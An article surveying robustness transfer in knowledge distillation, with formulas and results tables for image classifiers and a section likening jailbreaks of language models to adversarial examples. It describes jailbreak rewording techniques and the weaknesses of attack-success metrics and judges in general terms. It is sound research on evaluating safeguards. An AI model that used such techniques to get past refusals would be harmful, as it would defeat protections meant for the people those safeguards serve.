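# Transfer of adversarial robustness from teacher to student through distillation

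## Adversarial robustness, distillation and jailbreaks

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning model to keep giving correct or acceptable outputs when someone has deliberately altered its inputs to make it fail. Knowledge distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. If engineers make a teacher robust and then train a student to imitate it, is the student robust too?

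Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Distillation*, studied whether robustness passes from teacher to student in image classifiers, partly because training a robust model is slow. The usual method generates new attacks on the model for every batch of training data. If robustness transfers, a developer can do this slow training once, on one teacher, and then produce many small students for phones and other devices with little computing power. Small models also do less well when they go through robust training on their own, as Lee and Chung (2025) point out in *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation*. With language models, a similar question is whether the refusal of harmful requests passes from teacher to student.

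### Adversarial examples and the perturbation limit

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly, within a set limit, so that a model gets it wrong. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, mentions stop signs that vision systems mistook for speed limit signs.

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, state the definition formally. Take a classifier $g$ that gives each class $k$ a score $g_k$, and an image $x$ that it correctly puts in class $c$. Another valid image $z$ is an adversarial example for $g$ at $x$ if

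$$\arg\max_k \, g_k(z) \neq c \quad \text{and} \quad d(x,z) \leq \epsilon .$$

Here $d$ is a measure of distance and $\epsilon$ (epsilon) is the perturbation limit. Most work on robust distillation uses the $\ell_\infty$ distance, which is the largest change to any single pixel value. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, and the usual limit on CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, is 8/255. This lets the attacker change every pixel value in the image by up to 8. The usual limit varies by dataset (4/255 is common for ImageNet's larger photographs), and robustness figures measured at different limits are not interchangeable.

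### Adversarial training

The main defence is adversarial training, which means training a model on attacked versions of its inputs. It needs no teacher. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}} \left[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \leq \epsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y) \right]$$

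Here $\theta$ denotes the model's weights, $x$ and $y$ an image and its true label from the data distribution $\mathcal{D}$, $\delta$ the perturbation, and $L$ the loss, which grows as the model's output gets worse. The inner maximisation is the attack, which finds the permitted perturbation that most increases the loss for the current weights. The outer minimisation is the training, which adjusts the weights to reduce that loss. In practice, the training program attacks each batch, replaces the original images with the attacked ones, and takes an ordinary training step on them.

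No one can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so the program approximates it, usually with projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD relies on the input gradient, the direction and rate at which the model's loss changes as its input changes. It starts from the image, or from a random point close by, and repeats

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi \left( x^{t} + \alpha \, \mathrm{sgn}\, \nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y) \right).$$

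Each step moves every pixel value by a fixed amount $\alpha$ in whichever direction raises the loss. The projection $\Pi$ then brings any value beyond the limit back within it. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained with 7 steps of size 2 and a limit of 8. Every step requires a forward and a backward pass through the network, which accounts for most of the extra computation in adversarial training.

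### Why a robustness figure needs its attack

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack. A better attack might still succeed on images where this one failed, so measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true figure.

In Mądry and colleagues' paper, the accuracy of one robust CIFAR-10 network varies widely between attacks with the same perturbation limit. The network classifies 87.3% of unattacked test images correctly. Under white-box attacks, in which the attacker can read the network's weights and gradients, accuracy falls to 56.1% with a single gradient step, 50.0% with 7 steps of PGD and 45.8% with 20 steps. It is 86.0% under one form of black-box attack, in which the attacker runs PGD on an ordinarily trained copy of the network and feeds the results to the robust one.

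PGD can also fail outright. Croce and Hein describe how this can happen when all of a classifier's output scores are multiplied by a large constant. Its decisions don't change, but the probability of the chosen class comes so close to 1 that the computed gradient rounds to zero. PGD then has no gradient to follow, and the model wrongly appears robust. To address this, they proposed AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that adjust the step size automatically, one of them with a loss that rescaling does not affect. Another searches for the smallest change that flips the decision, and the last is a random search that uses no gradients. An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail on it.

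Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 models from published defence papers. Robust accuracy was lower than the original paper reported for all but one model, and more than 10 percentage points lower for 13 of them. One CIFAR-10 model fell from a reported 66.9% to 26.93%. AutoAttack has since become the common test, but Goldblum and colleagues' 2019 work predates it and relies on 20-step PGD, so their percentages are not directly comparable with those of later studies.

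Measured robustness also depends on which checkpoint is evaluated. Adversarially trained models are prone to robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy late in training falls on test data while still rising on training data. A method can therefore look several points stronger if a paper reports its best checkpoint instead of its last.

### The distillation loss and soft labels

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, gave distillation its name and its usual form. A classifier first computes a raw score $z_k$ for each class, called a logit, and then turns the logits into probabilities:

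$$p_k = \frac{\exp(z_k/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/\tau)}$$

The temperature $\tau$ is normally 1. Raising it flattens the probabilities without changing their order.

An ordinary training label names only one class, while a soft label is the teacher's full set of output probabilities. *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a cat photograph to which a teacher assigns 0.72 for cat, 0.20 for fox, 0.06 for dog and 0.02 for rabbit. The student learns that the picture shows a cat and that this cat looks rather like a fox. If those are the probabilities at temperature 1, raising the temperature to 2 changes them to roughly 0.50, 0.27, 0.15 and 0.08, which gives the small entries more weight in training. Hinton and colleagues argued that these small entries carry much of what the teacher has learned about how to generalise. Their example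 is a BMW, which is very unlikely to be mistaken for a garbage truck but still far more likely to be mistaken for one than for a carrot.

In Fang and colleagues' notation the loss for one training pair is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KD}} = \mathrm{CE}\big(p_S(x),\, y\big) + \lambda \, \mathrm{KL}\big(p_T(x) \,\|\, p_S(x)\big), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_k p_k \log \frac{p_k}{q_k}.$$

The first term is the usual cross-entropy loss, which fits the student's probabilities $p_S$ to the true label. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the teacher's probabilities $p_T$ and the student's, both at the raised temperature. It is zero when the two agree and grows fastest where the teacher assigns a class substantial probability and the student assigns it almost none. The weight $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. Goldblum and colleagues mostly drop the label term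 and train on the divergence alone.

In clean distillation, every $x$ in this formula is an ordinary, unattacked image, so no term in the loss involves a perturbed image $x+\delta$. Two networks can agree on every training image and still disagree on slightly perturbed versions of those images, so any robustness a student gets from clean distillation is a by-product of matching the teacher on unattacked images. Adversarial distillation is any distillation that trains the student on inputs attacked during training. One example is Adversarially Robust Distillation (ARD), the method that gave Goldblum and colleagues' paper its title.

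### Refusals, jailbreaks and two ways to distil a language model

A language model writes text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each position it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, much as an image classifier does for its classes. Logit distillation applies the classifier's recipe at each position in turn. For a prompt $x$ and a text $y$, the student minimises

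$$\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(p_T(\cdot \mid y_{<t}, x) \,\|\, p_S(\cdot \mid y_{<t}, x)\big),$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the text before position $t$. Older papers call this word-level distillation, a term that *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) translates for current models as matching token by token.

Sequence distillation trains the student only on text the teacher has written. Kim and Rush described the method for machine translation in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation* (2016). They train a teacher, have it produce an output for every training input, then train the student on those outputs. *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2023) treats this as supervised fine-tuning on teacher-generated text, and notes that the full token probabilities give a richer signal. Suppose a teacher receives a dangerous request and assigns 90% probability to the first word of a refusal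 and 10% to the first word of a helpful answer. Logit distillation passes on both probabilities. In sequence distillation, the student usually sees only a refusal and can't tell that the teacher might have complied. But sequence distillation doesn't need the teacher's probabilities, so it also works with a teacher that outsiders can reach only through a text interface.

Fang and colleagues describe a weakness of logit distillation that has no counterpart in image classification. During training the student continues a reference text, often one the teacher wrote, but in use it continues its own output. An early departure from what the teacher would write then changes the context for everything after it. A student could match the teacher closely in the middle of refusals and still begin its own answers differently.

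A refusal is when a model declines a harmful request, and a jailbreak is a prompt built to get past that refusal. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) make jailbreaks by rewording plain harmful requests with known techniques such as role-play, without changing the harm sought. A hardened model is a language model given extra training to keep refusing such prompts.

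The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful prompts that get an unsafe answer. Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, write it as

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{\text{number of unsafe responses}}{\text{number of unsafe prompts}} \times 100\% .$$

A lower rate of unsafe answers under attack means a safer model, whereas higher is better for robust accuracy. The rate is hard to interpret by itself. A student might give unsafe answers to half of all jailbreaks because it no longer refuses anything, or because it refuses plain requests but not disguised ones, and these two problems would need different remedies. Maple and colleagues therefore give a system each request in both plain and transformed form, and report the difference in the share of safe responses.

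A language model that refuses every request gets the best possible attack success rate, zero, whereas a classifier that declines to classify gets zero accuracy. Any refusal figure for a language model therefore needs to be reported alongside a measure of usefulness.

### Where the comparison with images is weak

*Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives several reasons for caution in treating jailbreaks as adversarial examples in text. The plainest is that jailbreaks have no agreed perturbation limit. Changes to images are limited because the right answer depends on the input. If an attacker replaces the cat with a dog, the classifier should change its answer. A harmful output is unwanted whatever the prompt was, so there is no natural point at which a prompt has changed too much to count. An attacker may add a paragraph of gibberish,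 invent a film script or write ten thousand words of preamble. The min-max formula is not well defined without a set to maximise over, and what developers call adversarial training for language models is often training against attacks they already know.

Text is also discrete. An attacker can raise a pixel value by two steps out of 255 but cannot move a word slightly towards another word, so the gradients that drive PGD give much poorer guidance. According to Rando and colleagues, automated search over prompts is close to random search, and the best attacks often come from human experts. An attack success rate on a fixed list of prompts is therefore a looser bound on the worst case than an AutoAttack figure. If a team writes its jailbreaks against the teacher and replays them on the student, a low success rate may mean only that the prompts were tailored to the teacher.

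A program can check an image classifier's output against the label, but to decide whether a text response is unsafe, researchers mostly use another language model, called the judge. Li and colleagues run their judge nine times on each response and take the majority vote, which makes the verdicts more consistent but doesn't correct any systematic bias. Rando and colleagues point out that many judges count every response that is not a refusal as a successful attack, even a harmless one, and that a defence built around a filter similar to the judge can get a near-perfect score without being much safer. Maple and colleagues found that their own judges tended to call safe responses unsafe.

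Benchmarks also differ in their prompts, attacks and scoring rules, so Maple and colleagues consider success rates from different benchmarks hard to compare. A teacher and its student should at least be tested on the same prompts and scored by the same judge. Even then, a small student's results are somewhat uncertain, because it may try to comply with a dangerous request but produce only vague or wrong instructions, and whether that counts as safe depends on the judge.

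### Converted successors

A converted successor is a model of a new architecture that developers make from an existing model by reusing its weights, distilling from it, or both. They usually do this to reduce running costs. Most language models are transformers, which compare each token with all the tokens before it, so the computation grows with the square of the text's length. Newer architectures need less computation for long texts, but training one from scratch repeats the expense of instilling knowledge that the old model already has. Conversion relies on an idea from Hinton and colleagues, who argued in 2015 that a network's knowledge is best seen as a mapping from inputs to outputs, independent of any particular set of weights. On that view, a developer can change a model's form and keep its knowledge. However, the training data for a conversion cover only part of the mapping, and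 if the old model was hardened against jailbreaks, its responses to them may lie almost entirely outside that part.

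## Distillation on ordinary inputs alone

### Two classifiers that agree on every data point

Take a dataset in which every point has two coordinates, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and $x_2$ happens to be 0 throughout. A classifier computes a score for each point and puts it in class A if the score is positive and in class B if it is negative. The teacher and the student compute

$$f_T(x) = 2x_1, \qquad f_S(x) = 2x_1 + 20x_2 .$$

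The extra term in the student's score is zero on every data point, so the student's and teacher's scores are identical and the distillation loss is zero. Training for longer, or on more data of the same kind, would not change this.

Both classifiers give the point $(1, 0)$ a score of 2. Suppose an attacker can move each coordinate by up to $\epsilon = 0.15$. The best attack on the teacher lowers $x_1$ to 0.85, which reduces the score to 1.7 and leaves the point in class A. The student imitates the teacher perfectly on ordinary inputs, but the attacker can change its prediction by also lowering $x_2$ to −0.15. The student's score becomes $2(0.85) + 20(-0.15) = -1.3$, which puts the point in class B.

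If the student's coefficient on $x_2$ is $w$ instead of 20, its worst score is $1.7 - 0.15|w|$, so the attack succeeds whenever $|w|$ exceeds about 11.3. Yet every value of $w$ gives zero loss, and gradient descent never changes $w$, because the gradient of the loss with respect to $w$ is proportional to $x_2$, which is always 0 on ordinary inputs. Whether this student ends up robust depends on things outside the imitation loss, such as its initial weights or a penalty on large weights.

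Shao, Yi and colleagues (2021), in *How and When Adversarial Robustness Transfers in Knowledge Distillation?*, make the point more generally. Let $h(x) = f_S(x) - f_T(x)$ be the difference between the student's and teacher's outputs. If the student matches the teacher perfectly on the training inputs, $h$ is zero at each of them, but its gradient there is unconstrained, so the two networks' predictions can differ very close to a training image. In the example, $h$ is $20x_2$, which has gradient $(0, 20)$ at every data point. They propose training the student to match the teacher's input gradients as well.

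Photographs are less extreme than this toy dataset because every pixel varies between pictures. Ordinary images still constrain a student more tightly in some directions than in others, and only experiments can show how much of a teacher's robustness transfers to the student.

### Defensive distillation

Early work on distillation and robustness did not use a robust teacher. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, proposed defensive distillation to make a network resist attacks rather than to make it smaller. The method trains an ordinary network, then trains a second network of the same architecture on the first one's soft labels. Both training runs use a high temperature $T$, up to 100, and the student runs at temperature 1 after training.

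Their argument concerned how strongly each output probability $F_i$ reacts to changes in the input $x$. With logits $z_l$, the derivative is

$$\nabla_x F_i = \frac{F_i}{T} \Big( \nabla_x z_i - \sum_l F_l \, \nabla_x z_l \Big).$$

For fixed logits, a higher temperature makes the output less sensitive to the input. Papernot and colleagues expected the weights to retain this low sensitivity after the temperature returned to 1, though they said the idea needed further formal analysis.

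Defensive distillation was tested on 100 images from each of two datasets. The attack was meant to push each image into each of the nine wrong classes while changing at most 112 input values. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, it succeeded on 95.89% of attempts without distillation and on 0.45% with it. On CIFAR-10 the rate fell from 87.89% to 5.11%. Accuracy on unattacked images changed by less than 1.4 percentage points. Distillation also shrank the gradients that the attack follows almost to zero. Their average size was below $10^{-40}$ for 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 8 images for the undistilled network. These results all came from one attack, which changes a few pixels by a large amount. *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (2016) added the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single gradient step, and found that the defence reduced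 its success too.

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, traced the vanishing gradients to the size of the logits. A network trained with its logits divided by $T$ learns to make them about $T$ times larger. They measured the average total size of the logits at 5.8 for an undistilled network and 482 for one distilled at $T = 100$. At temperature 1 the logits are no longer scaled down, and the gradient usually rounds to zero, the same failure that Croce and Hein later described for PGD. The argument from the derivative had assumed that the logits stayed fixed, but they grew enough in training to cancel the factor $1/T$.

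Carlini and Wagner repaired the attack by dividing the logits by $T$ again before computing the gradient. With that and two smaller changes, the attack reached its chosen wrong class on 96.4% of MNIST images against a distilled network, altering 36.4 pixels on average. It succeeded on 86% of images against an ordinary network, but Carlini and Wagner warn that the comparison isn't entirely fair because they had adapted the attack to distilled networks.

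Within weeks, Carlini and Wagner (2016) followed with a longer paper, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. They built three new attacks, which limit the number of changed pixels, the Euclidean ($\ell_2$) distance and the largest change to any pixel, respectively. All three succeeded on every image they tried against defensively distilled networks, on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. Distillation raised the average $\ell_2$ distance needed to reach a randomly chosen wrong class from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10, a benefit Carlini and Wagner judged marginal. They also broke the defence without using its gradients, by making high-confidence adversarial examples on an ordinary network and feeding them to the distilled one. The fast gradient sign method kept failing even after they divided the logits by $T$, and they could not explain why.

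*Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey, notes that defensive distillation can be seen as gradient masking, in which a defence denies the attacker a usable gradient but does not remove the adversarial examples. Carlini and Wagner drew the lesson that anyone who sees an attack fail should find out why. This applies to every robustness figure for a distilled student, because a student can acquire unhelpful gradients as well as real robustness, and a weak attack can fail against either. Takahashi, Takeishi and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation*, describe the view that later research has reached, that adversarial training is the real source of robustness and distillation can pass that robustness on.

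### Robust teachers, ordinary images

An ordinary teacher has no robustness to pass on to a student. Goldblum and colleagues confirmed this in 2019, then repeated the test with adversarially trained teachers. They used ResNet18 (about 11.2 million weights), WideResNet-34-10 (about 46.2 million) and MobileNetV2, a network designed for phones (about 2.3 million). One WideResNet teacher was trained with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that also penalises any difference between a network's outputs on an image and on the attacked version of it. The students saw only unattacked images and, in these runs, only the teacher's soft labels. Robust accuracy is measured under 20-step PGD with a perturbation limit of 8/255.

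| Dataset | Teacher | Teacher: clean / robust accuracy | Student | Student: clean / robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet18, ordinary training | 94.75% / 0.0% | ResNet18 | 94.92% / 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet18, ordinary training | 94.75% / 0.0% | MobileNetV2 | 93.53% / 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet18, adversarial training | 76.54% / 44.46% | ResNet18 | 76.13% / 40.13% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet18, adversarial training | 76.54% / 44.46% | MobileNetV2 | 76.86% / 38.21% |
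| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet, adversarial training | 84.41% / 45.75% | MobileNetV2 | 92.49% / 5.46% |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet, TRADES | 84.92% / 56.61% | MobileNetV2 | 85.6% / 21.69% |
| CIFAR-100 | WideResNet, adversarial training | 59.9% / 28.36% | MobileNetV2 | 25.54% / 1.30% |

A MobileNetV2 distilled from the robust ResNet18 without training on attacks keeps 86% of its teacher's robust accuracy with a fifth as many weights. The same student keeps 12% when distilled from the adversarially trained WideResNet, which is slightly more robust than the ResNet18, and 38% when distilled from the TRADES teacher, which is the most robust. A teacher's robust accuracy therefore does not reliably predict how much of it a student will keep. The problem persists when students train on attacks. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026), for example, lists a highly robust network as a "bad teacher".

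In the table, the student of the adversarially trained WideResNet scores 92.49% on unattacked images, eight points above its teacher's score and close to an ordinary network's, so it did not reproduce its teacher's behaviour on new images. The TRADES student is more like the two classifiers at the start of this section. Its clean accuracy is within a point of its teacher's, but it still loses 35 points of robust accuracy.

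The CIFAR-100 result is harder to interpret because the student barely learned the task. The dataset has 100 classes, many of which look alike, and the student classifies only 25.54% of unattacked images correctly, against the teacher's 59.9%. Its 1.30% robust accuracy is therefore weak evidence about robustness in particular. When Goldblum and colleagues gave the true labels a 5% weight in the loss, clean accuracy rose to 75.94% and robust accuracy fell to 0.02%, which is a much clearer failure of transfer.

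Masked gradients are unlikely to explain the good ResNet18 result. Goldblum and colleagues distilled at temperature 30 on CIFAR-10, but they trained their teachers without a raised temperature, so a student can match them without inflating its logits thirtyfold. Inflated logits masked the gradients in defensive distillation. Students of the ordinary teacher, distilled at the same temperature, scored 0.0% against PGD, so the attack could find usable gradients in them. Distilling from the robust ResNet18 at temperature 1 still gave 35.44%, compared with 38.65% at temperature 100.

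More varied images helped more than higher temperatures. With no data augmentation, the MobileNetV2 student reached 32.05% robust accuracy. Random horizontal flips raised this to 35.39%, random crops to 37.31%, and both together to 38.21%. (The caption for these results names a WideResNet teacher, but the figures match the ResNet18 runs.) Each altered copy of an image adds a point at which the student is trained to match the teacher, which constrains the student's outputs in more of the surrounding space. Goldblum and colleagues also tried adding adversarial examples made against the teacher, but reached only 38.33%. Those examples target the teacher's weak points, and the student's may lie elsewhere, as in the two-classifier example, where only the student can be attacked through $x_2$. Adversarial distillation methods such as ARD therefore compute their attacks against the student.

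### The cost of adding true labels

The true-label term in the usual distillation loss tends to improve accuracy. Goldblum and colleagues varied its weight for the pair in which robustness had transferred well, the robust ResNet18 teacher and the MobileNetV2 student.

| Weight on true labels | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 76.86% | 38.21% |
| 1% | 82.93% | 28.36% |
| 5% | 91.58% | 9.65% |
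| 10% | 92.34% | 7.96% |
| 30% | 92.33% | 7.54% |
| 50% | 92.14% | 2.73% |

Adding 1% of true labels lowers robust accuracy by ten points, and adding 5% lowers it by almost thirty. Clean accuracy rises almost as quickly, from 77% to 92%. The robust teacher misclassifies nearly a quarter of unattacked test images, and the label term rewards the student for doing better than the teacher on the training images. The student can do this using any pattern that predicts the label, including patterns that a small perturbation destroys. Clean accuracy clearly improves at every step from 0% to 10% while most of the robustness disappears, so a team that measured only clean accuracy would miss the loss.

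### Why two papers reached opposite verdicts

Goldblum and colleagues concluded that a student may inherit "a large amount of robustness" from clean distillation. Two years later, Shao and colleagues reported that standard distillation fails to preserve robustness. The two papers used different teachers for their main results. Goldblum and colleagues based their conclusion on an adversarially trained ResNet18 and reported that their WideResNet teachers did much worse. Shao and colleagues used a WideResNet on CIFAR-10.

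The difference in teachers explains only part of the gap. Both papers include a TRADES-trained WideResNet with a clean accuracy of 84.92% and a robust accuracy close to 56.6%, quite possibly the same network, and both distil it into a MobileNetV2. Goldblum and colleagues' student reaches a robust accuracy of 21.69%, and Shao and colleagues' student reaches 5.97%. The weight given to true labels may explain the difference. Shao and colleagues gave them half the weight in the loss, which they regard as standard, while Goldblum and colleagues gave them none. The clean accuracies fit this explanation, at 92.56% for the student trained with true labels and 85.6% for the one trained without them. Half weight on true labels had also ruined the transfer from Goldblum and colleagues' best teacher. The experiments are broadly consistent, and the papers differ mainly in what they count as ordinary distillation.

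"Fails" is also a matter of degree. Shao and colleagues tested the same CIFAR-10 networks at several perturbation limits.

| Network | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet teacher (TRADES) | 82.36% | 79.35% | 72.28% | 56.68% |
| MobileNetV2, clean distillation | 42.74% | 24.63% | 12.55% | 5.97% |
| MobileNetV2, ordinary training | 7.43% | 1.11% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

At the smallest perturbation limit, the distilled student has about half its teacher's robust accuracy and nearly six times that of a network trained without a teacher. Some robustness transferred even though half the loss came from true labels, but it gives little protection at the usual limit of 8/255.

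On ImageNet, they found that no robustness carried over to the student. An adversarially trained ResNet50 kept 59.4% accuracy under 40-step PGD with a perturbation limit of 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1, less than one step of the usual 255. Its ResNet18 student kept 1.5%, compared with 2.0% for a ResNet18 trained without a teacher. The student's clean accuracy was again higher than the teacher's, at 66.3% compared with 63.1%.

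Later papers have tended to repeat the claim that distillation on ordinary inputs does not transfer robustness. In *On the benefits of knowledge distillation for adversarial robustness*, Maroto, Ortiz-Jiménez and Frossard (2022) write that the clean distillation loss does not seem able to do so. This adds no independent evidence, because they cite Goldblum and colleagues, whose results were mixed. The loss they mean also includes a true-label term, and their claim is close to right for that version.

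### How far the figures can be trusted

All of these clean-distillation results come from PGD with 20 or 40 steps, and AutoAttack would probably lower them. The later papers report AutoAttack figures mostly for other kinds of network. Maroto and colleagues report them for students trained on attacked images. On ImageNet, Shao and colleagues report them for undistilled networks and for students trained with their own gradient-matching method.

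It is hard to judge how large the drop would be. For networks trained on attacks, it is often small. One such student in Takahashi and colleagues' experiments falls from 54.53% accuracy under PGD to 51.81% under AutoAttack. Networks trained only on ordinary images can fall much further. A vision transformer (an image classifier built like a language model) that Shao and colleagues tested on ImageNet kept 24.6% accuracy under PGD and 6.0% under AutoAttack at the same limit. A cleanly distilled student has also seen only ordinary images, but its soft labels came from a robust teacher, so its drop could be anywhere in this range. The 38.21% is therefore best treated as an upper bound. The failures are safer to rely on, since a stronger attack can only make them worse.

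Some papers still claim success with clean data on the basis of weak tests. Ullah, Zaidi and Munir (2025), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Through Adaptive Learning-Driven Multi-Teacher Knowledge Distillation*, distilled four adversarially trained teachers into one student on unattacked MNIST images. They report 92.98% accuracy under PGD, against 12.25% for an undistilled network, but did not run AutoAttack. A student with a single PGD-trained teacher scores 90.94% under PGD but only 40.91% under the fast gradient sign method at the same perturbation limit. PGD should be the harder attack to survive, so this reversal raises the suspicion that it wasn't working properly. Three of the four single-teacher students also have the same clean and robust accuracy as their teachers to two decimal places, which makes it unclear which networks the figures describe.

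Even if its reported robustness is taken at face value, clean distillation from a robust teacher is not the best way to make a small network robust. In Goldblum and colleagues' experiments, a MobileNetV2 adversarially trained without a teacher reached 46.90% accuracy under 20-step PGD, about eight points above the best cleanly distilled one. Recent students trained on adversarial examples do better still, even under a stronger test. *Collaboratively Guided Adversarial Robust Distillation with Teacher-Favorable Examples* (2026) reports a MobileNetV2 with 50.86% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack. Clean distillation's advantage is speed. On a single graphics card, Goldblum and colleagues needed 5.13 hours to distil a MobileNetV2 on clean images and 41.09 hours to train one adversarially.

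## Adding attacks to the distillation objective

Clean distillation does little to constrain how a student behaves near each training image. Adversarially Robust Distillation (ARD; Goldblum et al.) attacks the student during distillation and trains it to give the teacher's answer anyway. Most later methods change only one or two parts of ARD.

### One training step of ARD

For each batch of images, the training program first runs PGD against the student's current weights to search for the permitted perturbation that most raises the student's loss on the true label. It then adjusts the weights to move the student's output on the attacked image towards the teacher's output on the original image. It attacks the next batch using the updated weights, so the attacks change along with the student.

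In symbols, the student's weights $\theta$ solve

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}} \Big[ \alpha\tau^2\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p_T^\tau(x) \,\|\, p_S^\tau(x+\delta)\big) + (1-\alpha)\, \mathrm{CE}\big(p_S^\tau(x),\, y\big) \Big],$$

$$\delta = \arg\max_{\|\delta'\|_\infty \leq \epsilon} \mathrm{CE}\big(p_S^\tau(x+\delta'),\, y\big).$$

As before, $p_T$ and $p_S$ are the teacher's and student's probabilities, here at temperature $\tau$, and $\delta$ is the perturbation that PGD finds within the limit $\epsilon$. The factor $\tau^2$ compensates for the smaller gradients caused by dividing the logits by $\tau$. The weight $\alpha$ (unrelated to the step size in PGD) sets the balance between imitating the teacher under attack and fitting the true labels on ordinary images. As in their clean distillation, Goldblum and colleagues mostly leave out the label term ($\alpha = 1$), so they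 use the true label only in the attack. Their training attack used 10 PGD steps of 2/255.

At the point $(1, 0)$, the toy classifiers $f_T = 2x_1$ and $f_S = 2x_1 + 20x_2$ both score 2, so clean distillation on that point leaves the student unchanged. ARD's attack moves the point to $(0.85, -0.15)$, where the student's score is −1.3 and the target is still 2. Because $x_2$ is no longer zero, the loss has a gradient with respect to the coefficient 20, and training shrinks that coefficient. ARD trains the student to keep its score at 2 throughout the permitted region. This is a stricter requirement than the teacher itself meets, since the teacher scores only 1.7 at the attacked point.

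Goldblum and colleagues also tried using the teacher's output on the attacked image as the target, and both clean and robust accuracy fell.

### How a student can beat its teacher

The table gives their main CIFAR-10 results, with robust accuracy measured under 20-step PGD at 8/255.

| Student or network | Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | Adversarial training, no teacher | 76.54% | 44.46% |
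| MobileNetV2 | Adversarial training, no teacher | 80.50% | 46.90% |
| MobileNetV2 | ARD from the robust ResNet18 | 79.47% | 50.22% |
| ResNet18 | ARD from the robust ResNet18 | 79.49% | 51.21% |
| MobileNetV2 | ARD from the robust MobileNetV2 | 81.22% | 47.95% |
| MobileNetV2 | ARD from a TRADES WideResNet (56.61% robust) | 82.63% | 50.42% |
| MobileNetV2 | ARD from an ordinary ResNet18 (0.0% robust) | 84.18% | 44.61% |

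The MobileNetV2 student of the robust ResNet18 reaches 50.22% robust accuracy, almost six points above its teacher and 3.3 points above the same network adversarially trained without a teacher. Copying the teacher could hardly produce this result on its own, but ARD also puts the student through a form of adversarial training. In the last row, the teacher is an ordinary ResNet18 with no robustness to pass on, yet its ARD student reaches 44.61%, which gives an idea of how much this training contributes. Replacing that teacher with the robust ResNet18 raises robust accuracy by 5.6 points but lowers clean accuracy by 4.7.

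Using the teacher's outputs on unattacked images as the student's targets also helps, because the student is then not trained to copy the mistakes that the teacher makes under attack.

But the ResNet18 teacher was also easy to beat, since an adversarially trained MobileNetV2 with a fifth as many weights was already more robust. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Accuracy and Robustness of Student Models via Adaptive Adversarial Distillation*, repeated the ResNet-18 to ResNet-18 experiment with a better-trained teacher. Under AutoAttack, the teacher had 47.69% accuracy and its ARD student had 46.61%. When Goldblum and colleagues used the much more robust TRADES WideResNet as the teacher, their student scored six points below it. ARD can therefore produce a student that beats its teacher, but it doesn't do so reliably, and a gain over a weak teacher is partly due to the teacher's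 weakness.

ARD's more dependable advantage in the 2019 experiments was over clean distillation. On CIFAR-100, where clean distillation had failed, an ARD MobileNetV2 reached 27.64% robust accuracy, close to its teacher's 28.36% and well above the 22.80% from adversarial training alone. True labels also reduce robustness less in ARD. With the TRADES teacher on CIFAR-10, giving them 5% of the weight lowered robust accuracy from 50.42% to 46.28%, while the same weight lowered it by almost thirty points in clean distillation. A 50% weight, however, lowered ARD's robust accuracy to 13.09%.

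### What the attack maximises and what the student must match

The later methods differ from ARD mainly in the loss the attack maximises and the output the student must match. The table compares them, with $x'$ denoting the attacked image. It omits temperatures and any terms for clean images.

| Method | The attack maximises | The student minimises |
|---|---|---|
| ARD (2019) | $\mathrm{CE}(p_S(x'), y)$ | $\mathrm{KL}(p_T(x) \parallel p_S(x'))$ |
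| RSLAD (2021) | $\mathrm{KL}(p_T(x) \parallel p_S(x'))$ | $\mathrm{KL}(p_T(x) \parallel p_S(x'))$ |
| IAD (2021) | $\mathrm{CE}(p_S(x'), y)$ | A distillation loss weighted by the teacher's estimated reliability on $x'$ |
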